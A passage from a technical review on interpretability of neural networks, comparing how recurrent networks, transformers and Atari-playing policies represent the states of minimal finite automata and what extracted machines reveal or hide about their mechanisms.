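Of the network types tested, GRUs gave the cleanest clusters and simple networks with ReLU units gave the worst. In three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, the clusters became less mixed as accuracy improved.

### One cluster per transition

Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand from known DFAs. Each network has one hidden unit per transition (a state paired with the symbol read there). After every symbol, the unit for the latest transition is close to 1 and all the others are close to −1, so the hidden vectors form one cluster per transition.

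Two of the four transitions in running parity lead to Even: reading a 0 in Even and reading a 1 in Odd. The hand-built network distinguishes these two cases, so it stores the last symbol as well as the parity. It implements machine B, the four-state parity machine from earlier.

The extra states let this network detect each transition with a single unit. A unit in a simple recurrent network adds up weighted signals from the previous hidden state and the current symbol, then applies a threshold-like function. A unit for Odd would have to switch on if the old state was Odd or the new bit is 1, but not both. No single threshold on a weighted sum of these two signals can do this. With one unit per transition, each unit only has to detect one state and one symbol occurring together, which a threshold can do.

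An architecture can therefore favor redundant states for reasons unrelated to how training merges states. To test whether training would preserve such clusters, Muškardin and colleagues added noise to the weights of hand-built networks and trained them again. K-means with 6n clusters was perfect for 90 of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy. The languages had at most six symbols, so 6n clusters were enough to give each transition its own. The result is consistent with one cluster per transition but does not prove that the networks kept that arrangement.

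A similar structure appears in much smaller networks. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained networks with two hidden units to add binary numbers one digit at a time. The minimal Moore machine for this task has four states, one for each combination of carry and output digit. A loss function that penalizes both low and excessive confidence helped the networks form four stable zones that match these states.

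Anselmi then simplified the weights of one trained network by hand and proved that every input takes each zone into the interior of the correct next zone. The network therefore adds numbers of any length correctly. Inside the zones, its hidden vectors lie on six curves, one for each combination of the old carry and the sum of the two new digits (0, 1 or 2). A slight change to the weights can turn the six curves into twelve regions, one for each transition of the four-state machine. The proof still holds after this change, so the number of finer regions can double while the behavior and the four zones stay the same.

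### When several minimal states look like one

Michalenko and colleagues found that trained networks held a coarser set of states than the minimal automaton. When their classifiers could not reliably recover the minimal states, the researchers repeatedly merged the pair of states that most improved accuracy. Merging any two states makes classification easier, so they also tried random mergers for comparison, and these improved accuracy less.

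The merged states often had similar roles. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined states that both allow any number of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the early mergers tended to join states for the same position in the string. Michalenko and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned such patterns as units and reused the same hidden states for them.

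The distinctions may be missing because the networks were inexact. Michalenko and colleagues required only a threshold accuracy and trained each network on 1,000 strings, half of them accepted. The lower bound on hidden states therefore need not apply, although the researchers did not link particular mergers to particular errors.

Rare strings could explain how such a network still reached the threshold. The rejected training strings came from swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted ones. If few of them contained a continuation that separates two states, merging those states would have lowered accuracy only slightly. This explanation fits the training procedure, but Michalenko and colleagues did not measure how often the separating continuations occurred.

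It is also possible that the networks kept the states apart in a form that the classifiers missed, but the evidence is mostly against this. Nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones, and even one with more parameters than it needed never fitted its training data perfectly. A nonlinear classifier can detect some distinctions that a linear one misses, such as parity in the circle network. But it can still miss very small differences, like those between even and odd states in the halving network after many steps.

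Inexact recognition is the best-supported explanation. The results of Muškardin and colleagues also support it. They trained on 50,000 strings until a network made no errors on its validation strings for three passes in a row, and logistic regression then usually separated every minimal state. However, the two studies also used different languages and network types, so the amount of training may not account for the whole difference.

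The training signal may also matter. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) found in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* that training networks only to accept or reject strings did not produce well-separated hidden states on difficult real-world data, such as word inflections. They instead trained networks to predict an output at every step and added a penalty that encourages stable states. Parity training on all strings up to length 10 also gives feedback at every step, because every prefix is itself a training string.

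### States that blur on long inputs

A network can also hold the minimal states on short inputs but lose them on long ones. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) study this in affine networks in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. For any given input symbol, an affine network computes its next hidden vector as a linear function of the current one plus a constant. Mamba and several other recent recurrent architectures are affine.

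An affine network can't correct errors that move one state toward another. Suppose a one-unit parity network represents even as 1 and odd as −1. Reading 11 must return both values to where they started. Because the network is affine, reading 11 changes h to ah + b, so a + b = 1 and −a + b = −1, which gives a = 1 and b = 0. A value that has drifted from 1 to 0.9 is therefore still 0.9 after the network reads 11, and later errors add to the drift.

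Chung and colleagues prove the same for any number of units and states, including networks with several hidden states per minimal state. A network with tanh units can avoid the problem because its response can flatten near each state, which shrinks small errors.

The networks were trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 1,000, on three tasks: parity, counting modulo 6, and combining rearrangements of three objects. Networks with tanh units kept at least 90% accuracy at length 1,000 on all three. Most affine networks fell below 90% before length 1,000 on at least one task, although several reached that length on parity. On the rearrangement task, the length at which they failed could be predicted from the length at which the spread of hidden vectors within a state reached half the distance between the closest states.

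A machine extracted from such a network using short strings can contain every minimal state and still misrepresent the network's behavior on longer ones. As strings get longer, the vectors for two states eventually overlap and the readout can no longer separate them, even though the network hasn't merged the states by design.

### Errors from coarser states, redundancy from finer ones

If two minimal states share a hidden vector, the network must make an error on some continuation. In the email language, for example, researchers could test the merged states with continuations that separate them. If the network answered correctly every time, the classifier would be the more likely cause of the apparent merger.

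When a network's hidden states are coarser than the states of the task's minimal automaton, an accurate extraction should produce a different machine, even if the network passed its original accuracy test.

A network can distinguish more states than the minimal automaton without making any errors, so researchers have to look for the extra states in the hidden vectors before minimization merges them. Finding these states does not show how the network stores each one. For example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that 30 recurrent networks with perfect parity accuracy differed in how many hidden units carried the parity.

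## Different mechanisms behind the same minimal machine

Two systems can work differently even if neither has any redundant states. Suppose a parity device stores the parity bit in three cells, flips all three whenever it reads a 1, and outputs the value most cells hold. It only reaches two states, 000 and 111, so it is isomorphic to a device with a single cell. But if one cell sticks, the three-cell device keeps giving correct answers and the one-cell device doesn't.

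An extracted machine lists whole states and the transitions between them. It doesn't show which parts of the network represent a state, or whether the network goes through the states one after another.

### Which units carry the parity

He and colleagues looked for the parts that carry parity in thirty GRUs with six hidden units each. They trained each network to output the parity after every bit of a six-bit string, and all thirty reached perfect accuracy on all 64 strings. On strings of up to six bits, all thirty behave like the two-state table.

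The measurement used interchange interventions, which replace some activations in one run with those from a run on another input. For a given set of hidden units, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a base prefix, a donor prefix and a suffix, each three bits long.
2. Run the network on the two prefixes separately.
3. Build a mixed hidden state, in which the units in the set have their values from the donor run and the other units have theirs from the base run.
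4. Let the network read the suffix from this mixed state. The intervention succeeds if the output is the parity of the donor prefix followed by the suffix.

For example, with base prefix 100, donor prefix 110 and suffix 010, the correct output is "even" for the base string 100010 and "odd" for the donor string 110010. If the network outputs "odd" after the swap, the swapped units carried the donor prefix's parity.

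There are 512 combinations of prefixes and suffix, and 64 possible sets of units. He and colleagues calculated the exact success rate of every set and found the smallest with a rate above 0.9. Swapping no units succeeds about half the time, because the two prefixes have the same parity in half of the combinations. To score above 0.9, a set has to succeed in more than 80% of the other half.

| Units in the smallest sufficient set | Number of networks |
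|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

The size of a set doesn't show how its units divide up the information. The three-cell device would score two because any two of its cells form a majority. The circle network from earlier would also score two, but because its parity depends on both of its units together.

The sizes also depend on the threshold. Between two training checkpoints of one network, He and colleagues found a point where the best three-unit set crosses the 0.9 threshold and the size drops from four to three. The network's accuracy is perfect on both sides, so a difference of one unit may reflect only a slight difference in the weights.

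The test is also limited because all the prefixes have the same length. In the roundabout parity device, the cell for the parity of the length holds the same value after any three-bit prefix, so swapping only the cell for the parity of the zeros would always succeed. This would suggest that one cell carries the parity, although the output depends on both. Prefixes of different lengths would show that the other cell matters, and they might also enlarge some of the sets in the trained networks.

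Similar differences appear in language models. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small transformer, that differed only in their random seeds. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. This time, they swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate, but two needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. For the last model, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

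They also followed one run through training. From step 20,000 on, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, while the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A network can therefore reorganize internally with little change in accuracy.

### A match at only one delay

He and colleagues also built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that give the same output probabilities, but only at a delay of two steps. The recurrent network has four binary units. At each step, every unit takes the parity of the other three, and the units are correct with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the chain, each unit copies the one before it and is correct with a probability of about 0.697. The input to both systems is the starting value of unit 1. The output is the value, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain.

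Without errors, the recurrent network would return its input after two steps. After the second step, unit 1 holds the parity of the values that units 2, 3 and 4 had after the first. Each of those values was a parity that included unit 1's original bit. That bit therefore enters three times and remains, while the other original bits each enter twice and cancel out.

When updates can go wrong, the output is right if an even number of the four updates involved go wrong, which has a probability of about 0.578. The chain's output is right if both copying steps succeed or both fail, which also has a probability of about 0.578 (0.697² + 0.303²). The two probabilities match for all 16 starting states.

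The input reaches the output through three other units in the recurrent network but along a single path in the chain. He and colleagues chose the pair to study integrated information, a quantity that one theory of consciousness relies on. Integrated information is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

After one step, the recurrent network's output depends on units 2, 3 and 4 and not on the input, while unit 2 of the chain holds a noisy copy of the input. From some starting states, the output probabilities of the two systems differ by 0.477. After three steps, they differ by up to 0.074. Someone who always waited two steps could never tell the systems apart, but varying the delay would reveal the difference.

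He and colleagues prove that every network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output probabilities at any one chosen delay. They build it by copying all the units for each step. Having the same minimal machine is a much stronger condition, because it requires a match on every input sequence.

A feed-forward system with a fixed number of layers can't compute running parity on strings of every length. If it reads one symbol per step and has T layers, a symbol stops affecting the output once it has passed through all of them. The system therefore gives the same output for a 1 followed by more than T zeros as for a 0 followed by the same number of zeros. These strings have different parity, so one of the outputs must be wrong. Behavior on all sequences can thus rule out some mechanisms that behavior at one delay can't.

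### Combining transitions in a tree

A transformer is also feed-forward within each pass through its layers, but this argument does not apply to it because every position can read all the earlier symbols directly. The transformer can therefore compute an automaton's final state without going through the states in order.

The method works because each input symbol defines a function from states to states. In running parity, 0 means "keep" and 1 means "flip". Applying two of these functions in a row gives another function. For example, flip followed by flip is keep, and flip followed by keep is flip. A network can therefore combine neighboring symbols before it has computed which state the machine was in when it reached them.

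The table shows both methods on the string 10110101. The tree rows contain only the entries needed for the final answer.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step by step: state | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd | Odd | Even | Even | Odd |
| Tree: single symbols | flip | keep | flip | flip | keep | flip | keep | flip |
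| Tree: after layer 1 | | flip | | keep | | flip | | flip |
| Tree: after layer 2 | | | | flip | | | | keep |
| Tree: after layer 3 | | | | | | | | flip |

After layer 1, the entry at position 4 covers symbols 3 and 4, two flips that combine into a keep. After layer 2, the entry at position 8 covers the last four symbols. Layer 3 combines it with the entry for the first four. The result is a flip, which takes the start state Even to Odd. The step-by-step method gives the same answer.

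For eight symbols, the step-by-step method needs eight updates in a row, while the tree needs three layers and never computes the state after three, five, six or seven symbols. In general, the tree needs about log₂ T layers for T symbols, or seven for 100 symbols. If the network has to answer at every position, each position can run its own tree, and the trees share many of their entries.

This works for any finite automaton. With n states, each function is a list of n next states, and applying one list after another gives a third. How the lists are grouped doesn't affect the result, although the order of the symbols usually does. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses this structure as a general model of state tracking, treating a sequence of updates as a product in a finite monoid, a finite set with an associative way of combining two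 elements and a neutral element that changes nothing.

Affine recurrent networks, in which each symbol changes the hidden state h to ah + b, can also use a tree. A step with (a₁, b₁) followed by one with (a₂, b₂) is equivalent to a single step with (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) explains that a computer can therefore group the steps into a tree and still recover every hidden state. The parity network that multiplies a single number by 1 or −1 is an example of an affine recurrent network.

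### Shortcuts in trained transformers

The tree is an example of what Liu and colleagues called a shortcut in 2022, a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. They used a tree of this kind to prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut, and the transformer's width needs to grow only with the number of states or its square.

Many automata also have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with input length. For parity, a single transformer layer can add up the bits and reduce the sum modulo 2. Its intermediate variable is the number of ones, which the minimal machine never stores.

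Other automata break down into simpler parts. A counter modulo 6 can run as two separate counters, one modulo 2 and one modulo 3, because the two remainders together determine the count modulo 6. Liu and colleagues use a theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes to break a large class of automata, called solvable, into modular counters and resettable memory cells. The depth of the network then depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input.

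Even a small automaton can fall outside this class. For example, one with five states tracks the position of one of five objects as even permutations rearrange them. Constant depth isn't enough for this automaton unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. The minimal machine therefore helps determine which shortcuts are possible, but not which of them a network uses. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is an open question when training favors an algebraic shortcut over a tree or a step-by-step solution.

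Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. The networks saw at most a million strings during training, far too few to memorize the task. The researchers did not work out in general which shortcut each network had learned. On parity, however, accuracy dropped on strings in which the number of ones had been rare in training, as one would expect if a network counts the ones and has to learn from examples which counts are odd.

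LSTMs made no such errors, and neither did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out intermediate states and give more weight to recent tokens. These transformers worked step by step and stayed accurate on longer strings, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the mechanism.

Because of these errors, the shortcut networks share a minimal machine with the step-by-step networks only on inputs similar to the training data. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports the same split on three small tasks, including parity and permutations of three objects. Beyond the training length, an LSTM remained exact, while the transformers were exact on at most three strings in a thousand.

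### Two algorithms for permutations

Transformers can also learn different shortcuts for the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each permutation. The minimal machine has six states for three objects and 120 for five, one for each possible order. Each model learned one of two algorithms, and runs that differed only in the order of the training examples sometimes produced different ones.

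One is the associative algorithm, which applies the tree to permutations. The other, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes whether the combined permutation is even or odd. This takes only a few layers because parity depends only on how many inputs are odd. The algorithm then uses a tree to find the rest of the answer. With three objects, there are three even orders and three odd ones, so the tree picks one order out of three.

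To see how information moves through a model, Li and colleagues took two sequences that differ only in their first permutation. They ran the model on the altered sequence but restored the original activations in one layer, from the first position up to some later one. If this brings back the original answer, the restored activations still contained the information needed at the last position. In a tree, this information moves right in steps that double with each layer, so the researchers must restore exponentially longer prefixes in deeper layers.

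Both kinds of model showed this exponential pattern. A step-by-step algorithm would instead move the information one position per layer, so the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, the study's main model, would cover only a small part of the sequence. Li and colleagues found no evidence of such an algorithm.

Several tests separated the two algorithms:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
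| Restoring part of the prefix in the middle layers | no separate effect on parity | can bring back the answer except for its parity |
| Linear probe for parity | fails, or works only in the final layer | works from an intermediate layer |
| Attention in early layers | no heads that single out odd permutations | some heads attend to odd permutations |
| Order of learning | parity and full answer improve together | parity comes first |
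| Length at which accuracy falls below 98% | same for parity and full answer | longer for parity |

Classifying a model by its probes always gave the same result as classifying it by its restored activations. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary signs of each algorithm but don't prove that a model follows it exactly. Still, all five differences would be hard to explain if the models worked in the same way.

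Initial training on another task could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity later learned the parity-associative algorithm. Randomly initialized models first trained to predict the next symbol in documents with artificial "topics" always learned the associative algorithm. In a control, initial training on random sequences made no difference.

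The associative models generally worked on longer sequences. Over a range of lengths, a parity-associative model still computes the parity reliably but not the full answer. Zhang and Li's transformers failed in much the same way, tracking whether a permutation was even or odd long after they could no longer track the exact permutation.

### Is it one mechanism at different levels of detail?

A skeptic could say that these are all the same mechanism, described at different levels of detail. Two computers with different chips can run the same program, and comparing their transistors would exaggerate the difference between them. Counting the hidden units that carry parity may exaggerate the difference between the networks in the same way.

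Recent evidence shows that the mistake is easy to make. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that can perform a task largely on its own. The task here was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the answer is D. They extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words.

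Circuits for different frequency bands shared only 37% to 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. Repeated searches within one band gave circuits that differed almost as much, so the differences between bands don't by themselves show specialization. Connections that the search selected for only one band helped 81% to 97% as much on the other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, the researchers could swap internal activations between bands almost as if the bands were the same. They conclude that the search picked different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

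The tests can detect real differences in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

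A coarse test can also hide a difference, because it can make an incomplete circuit look almost complete. When the researchers kept only the connections that all the frequency conditions shared, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. In the coarser test, they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, and accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99.

These comparisons are between circuits in the same model, so they can't show whether two separately trained networks share a mechanism. But they suggest a reasonable standard: a coarser description preserves a difference in mechanism if it still predicts different results for some intervention.

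By this standard, the differences among the thirty parity networks may not count. He and colleagues checked every set of units, so the sizes they found don't depend on where a search happened to stop among several equivalent sets. But if we describe each network as having one variable, the parity, stored in however many units it takes, then swapping that variable has nearly the same effect in every network. The skeptic's comparison with computer chips seems fair here, although the number of units still matters for predicting what happens when one fails.

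A step-by-step solution and a tree still respond differently to interventions. Suppose someone changes the parity stored after the seventh symbol just before the network processes the eighth. In a step-by-step network, the next answer changes too. In a transformer with a tree for each position, the answer stays the same, because position 8 combines its own symbol with earlier entries from positions 7, 6 and 4 and never reads the finished answer at position 7. Following the minimal machine's arrows would therefore give the wrong prediction for the transformer. The two solutions are the same only in a description of behavior, which leaves out all intermediate states.

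Recurrent networks with updates of the form ah + b are a harder case. The same trained weights can run by applying the updates step by step or by combining them in a tree, and changing a stored hidden state partway through could give different results in the two programs. It seems more natural to call this one network run in two ways, because what it learned is the same in both.

The two permutation algorithms look alike if we say only that both combine blocks of permutations in a tree. They differ once we include parity as a separate variable, because restoring part of the prefix can bring back everything except the parity in one kind of model but not in the other. Including parity also explains why one kind of model can still get the parity right on sequences too long for it to get the full answer.

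## Minimal machines for game-playing and control policies

Researchers know the minimal machine in advance when they train a network on parity or permutations, but not when they train one to play a video game. A game-playing network is a policy, meaning it chooses an action after each observation, here a frame of the game. Koul and colleagues extracted Moore machines from recurrent policies for six Atari games, and some of the machines were surprisingly small. One for Pong, a table-tennis game, had three states and reached the maximum score of 21.

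### Making the network discrete

Grids and clustering leave the network alone and sort its hidden vectors afterwards. Koul and colleagues instead build discrete states into the network, using a method they call quantized bottleneck insertion. It relies on autoencoders, which are networks that compress a vector into a short code and then reconstruct the vector from the code. Here, every entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1. The method goes as follows:

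1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each frame.
2. Train one autoencoder to reconstruct the hidden states and another to reconstruct the features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that it has to work with the reconstructed vectors instead of the originals.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.
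5. Run the combined network and record every transition: the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action.
6. Build a Moore machine with one state for each memory code that occurred and one input symbol for each observation code.
7. Minimize it with the Paull–Unger method, and merge input symbols that have the same effect in every state.

Training the autoencoders takes two tricks. Rounding to −1, 0 or 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure treats the rounding step as if it changed nothing. The usual activation function, tanh, is also steep around zero, which makes it hard for a unit to settle there. Koul and colleagues replace it with

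φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

whose slope at zero is exactly zero.

A memory code with 64 entries has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Pong network visited fewer than 400 of them.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial tasks with known minimal machines. In each task, the agent has to name which of four modes the environment is in. In "Amnesia", every observation reveals the current mode. In "Blind", observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent can track them by counting steps. In "Tracker", observations are informative only at certain moments, so the agent has to both count steps and use the observations. In 11 of 12 settings, the minimized machine matched the known one, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 each for Blind and Tracker. In the other setting, the discretized network was only 98% accurate, and its machine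 still had 50 states after minimization.

### Three states for Pong

The table gives the Atari results for memory codes with 64 entries and observation codes with 400.

| Game | Score of the original network | Score of the discretized network | States before minimization | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
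| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 | 14 | 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 | 12 | 29 |

The Pong agent had three possible actions, so a Moore machine that uses all of them needs at least three states. In the minimized machine, each observation symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the latest observation determines the action, as in Amnesia. The machines for Bowling and Freeway resemble Blind. They have only one observation symbol, so they play a fixed sequence of actions whatever appears on the screen (open-loop control). The Freeway policy presses "up" at every step.

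Koul and colleagues describe the Pong machine as a set of rules from observations to actions "with no memory necessary". The machine supports this claim about behavior, at least for the games they recorded. But they also write that in some games the networks "do not use memory in a meaningful way", which is a claim about mechanism. A network could keep the ball's speed in its hidden state, combine it with the current frame and arrive at the same actions, and its minimal machine would be the same.

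The 373 memory codes are also inconclusive. The network updates its hidden state with the current frame before it chooses the next action, so the codes may differ only because the frames differ.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) provide more direct evidence in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They shrank the memory vector of a separately trained Pong agent by 1% at each moment of a game and measured how much its action scores changed. The scores changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary, because the agent might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, but it still shows that the memory has some influence on the action scores. This agent therefore used its memory in a game that another agent's minimal machine plays perfectly without any, though we don't know whether the network behind that machine also used its memory.

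### What the minimal machines merged

Danesh and colleagues, who included two of the researchers behind the original method, later concluded that minimal machines were a poor starting point for understanding a policy. They trained recurrent policies for seven Atari games and three control tasks and extracted machines with two code sizes for each. They were particularly interested in decision points, states where the next state depends on the observation.

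| Game | States before minimization | Decision points before | States after | Decision points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (smaller codes) | 383 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pong (larger codes) | 384 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bowling (smaller codes) | 608 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Boxing (smaller codes) | 1,274 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (larger codes) | 895 | 34 | 9 | 9 |

Their main complaint is that minimization merges situations that look quite different to a person. In the Ms. Pac-Man machine, for example, a single state covers an early frame, a quiet moment mid-game, a moment when a ghost is very close, and a frame near the end when little food is left.

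This alone doesn't show that anything went wrong, since a parity machine correctly merges the strings 1 and 111, which also look different.

The decision points reveal a more serious problem. In Pong, minimization turned a machine with no decision points into one where every state is a decision point. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a recorded run repeats three steps forever:

| State | Action | Recorded transition |
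|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | left | on x, go to 2 |
| 2 | left | on y, go to 3 |
| 3 | right | on z, go to 1 |

The six other combinations of state and symbol never occurred, so they are blank. States 1 and 2 have the same action and no recorded symbol separates them, so the Paull–Unger method can merge them into one state that stays put on x and moves to state 3 on y. The resulting two-state machine seems to respond to the screen, going right after y and left after x or z.

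We could also fill in the blanks so that every symbol moves the machine to the next state, which gives a three-state clock that ignores the screen. Both machines reproduce the run exactly. The method picks the two-state machine because it is smaller, but its size is no evidence of what the network responds to.

Something similar probably happened in Pong and Boxing. If a table is complete and no state's successor depends on the observation, the action depends only on the number of steps so far. The same must be true of the minimal machine, so it can't have decision points. The new decision points must therefore come from filled-in blanks, or from short loops that Danesh and colleagues unroll and may not count as decisions. The Boxing table could easily have had many blanks, because it has about 1.6 million entries (1,274 states times 1,270 observation symbols) and filling each one would take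 at least one step of play.

### Decision points and functional pruning

Danesh and colleagues start from the unminimized machine instead and simplify only its diagram, keeping every real decision point. They replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow and merge parallel arrows between the same two states. They also unroll loops that only look like decisions and set aside the opening and closing stretches where the player's actions have no effect.

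The 384-state Pong machine had one remaining decision point, which it reached once per round before entering one of three loops. To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues compared frames that led to different loops, using an attribution method that divides the difference between two observation codes among the frames' pixels. The frames were almost identical, but the ball's position differed slightly because it starts in a different place in even and odd rounds. The policy was entering different loops in even and odd rounds.

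Danesh and colleagues then tested whether this mattered for playing well, with a procedure they call functional pruning. At each decision point, they remove the branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and send the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance, they leave the branch out. In Pong, they could remove all but one of the loops without lowering the score. They compare the original policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an even number.

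After pruning, none of the machines for the seven Atari games had any decision points left, and no score had dropped. One Ms. Pac-Man machine gained 20 points. The result was the same for policies trained with a different algorithm, R2D2, although these scored far higher in some games, such as Space Invaders (about 51,000 instead of 1,820).

Danesh and colleagues found that a policy can play Pong without observations, and Koul and colleagues found that a policy can play it without memory. These findings are compatible because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same frames. A policy can therefore choose its next action either from the current frame or by tracking its position in the sequence.

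### What pruning leaves open

Danesh and colleagues say that pruning isn't meant to preserve the machine's logic. Pruning produces a different policy with a similar score, so it shows what good play requires rather than how the network computes its actions. In the discretized Pong network, the hidden state still took different paths in even and odd rounds, whether or not this helped the network win.

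In a deterministic game, an open-loop policy can always match another policy's score, because replaying the same actions gives the same result. Danesh and colleagues reply that a network needn't learn such a policy, and that most of their unpruned machines did branch on observations. This is fair, but it doesn't show that a machine without decision points comes from a network whose actions don't depend on the screen. Suppose a policy always moves the paddle toward the ball. In a deterministic game, it receives the same frames in the same order in every game. If each step gets its own memory code, the extracted machine is a chain with no decision points, even though every action depended on where the ball was.

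To tell the difference, a researcher has to show the policy a frame that doesn't normally occur at that point. Greydanus and colleagues did this by blurring small patches of the frame and measuring how the action scores changed. While their Pong agent was lining up its winning shot, blurring its paddle changed the scores, but blurring the ball changed them very little. They concluded that the agent exploited the game's determinism, which fits what Danesh and colleagues found later. But the agent's output depended on part of the screen, so it wasn't just playing back a fixed sequence.

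Pruning is more informative when the task has some randomness, as the control tasks do. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart from varying starting positions, pruning reduced a machine from six decision points to two without lowering the score. The remaining two make sense, since the machine switches from pushing left to pushing right, for example, once the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, 184 of 195 decision points remained in one machine and 230 of 249 in the other, so the procedure doesn't remove branches indiscriminately.

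The unminimized machine also differs from the original network. Its states are the codes of an autoencoder, so they depend on the size of the code. Pong had two decision points with larger codes and none with smaller ones, so the smaller codes would not have revealed the branch for even and odd rounds. Space Invaders had fewer decision points with larger codes (35) than with smaller ones (102).

A machine extracted from a fine-tuned network can describe a noticeably worse player than the original network. In Koul and colleagues' Breakout experiment, the original network scored 773, while the discretized network scored 25 before fine-tuning and 415 after. The fine-tuned network fell short partly because it never learned to press the fire button after clearing the first board, so it waited until the game timed out.

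The approach worked less well in larger and more random settings. When Danesh and colleagues tried stochastic versions of the Atari games, the sequences of states from different episodes overlapped a little but consisted mostly of states that occurred in only one episode. They suggest that the discretization may be inadequate, or that the policies may store many open-loop patterns and match each new situation to the nearest one. A growing number of states isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the halving network from earlier gives more states with every finer grid even though it only tracks parity and length.

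### Why the minimal Lunar Lander machines scored lower

Both of Danesh and colleagues' Lunar Lander machines did worse after minimization. Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, a catalog page for Koul's code, lists further cases, including one from the Atari game Chopper Command. These drops are unexpected because minimizing a complete machine can't change its behavior, so its score should change only by chance, when the episodes are random.

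| Task | Reported by | States before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Danesh and colleagues | 1,426 → 41 | 180.4 → 165 |
| Lunar Lander | Danesh and colleagues | 1,389 → 19 | 204.9 → 147 |
| Lunar Lander | Ecosyste.ms | 1,502 → 52 | 198 → 115 |
| Acrobot | Danesh and colleagues | 12 → 3 | −77.1 → −80 |
| Acrobot | Danesh and colleagues | 42 → 3 | −77.1 → −86 |
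| Acrobot | Ecosyste.ms | 769 → 11 | −73.95 → −89.4 |
| Chopper Command | Ecosyste.ms | 3,710 → 38 | 4,000 → 1,890 |

Functional pruning, which is allowed to change behavior, cost Danesh and colleagues' two Lunar Lander machines only about eight points each.

Missing transitions are the most likely explanation. A correct Paull–Unger reduction keeps every recorded transition, so the smaller machine can start to act differently only at a combination of state and observation that was never recorded. The first Lunar Lander table has about 1.6 million combinations, and because the task is random, a new episode can easily reach an unrecorded one. The minimized machine then follows whatever transition made the merger possible, which may be a bad one for landing.

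This is not settled, for two reasons. Scores vary because episodes are random, so chance could explain a drop of 15 points, although it is less likely to explain why all six Lunar Lander and Acrobot scores fell. The Chopper Command result is also hard to explain. If that game was deterministic like Koul and colleagues' other Atari games, the minimized machine should have replayed the recorded game and earned the same score. Either the test games differed from the recorded ones or something else went wrong, such as a software error.

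A direct check would be to record each time the minimized machine uses a transition that was blank in the original table during test episodes. If missing transitions explain the difference, the minimized machine should match the unminimized one in every episode where it uses no such transition.

### Machines that replace the network

An engineer may want a small machine as a replacement for the network. The machine then has to perform well and be easy to check, but its internal workings don't have to resemble the network's.

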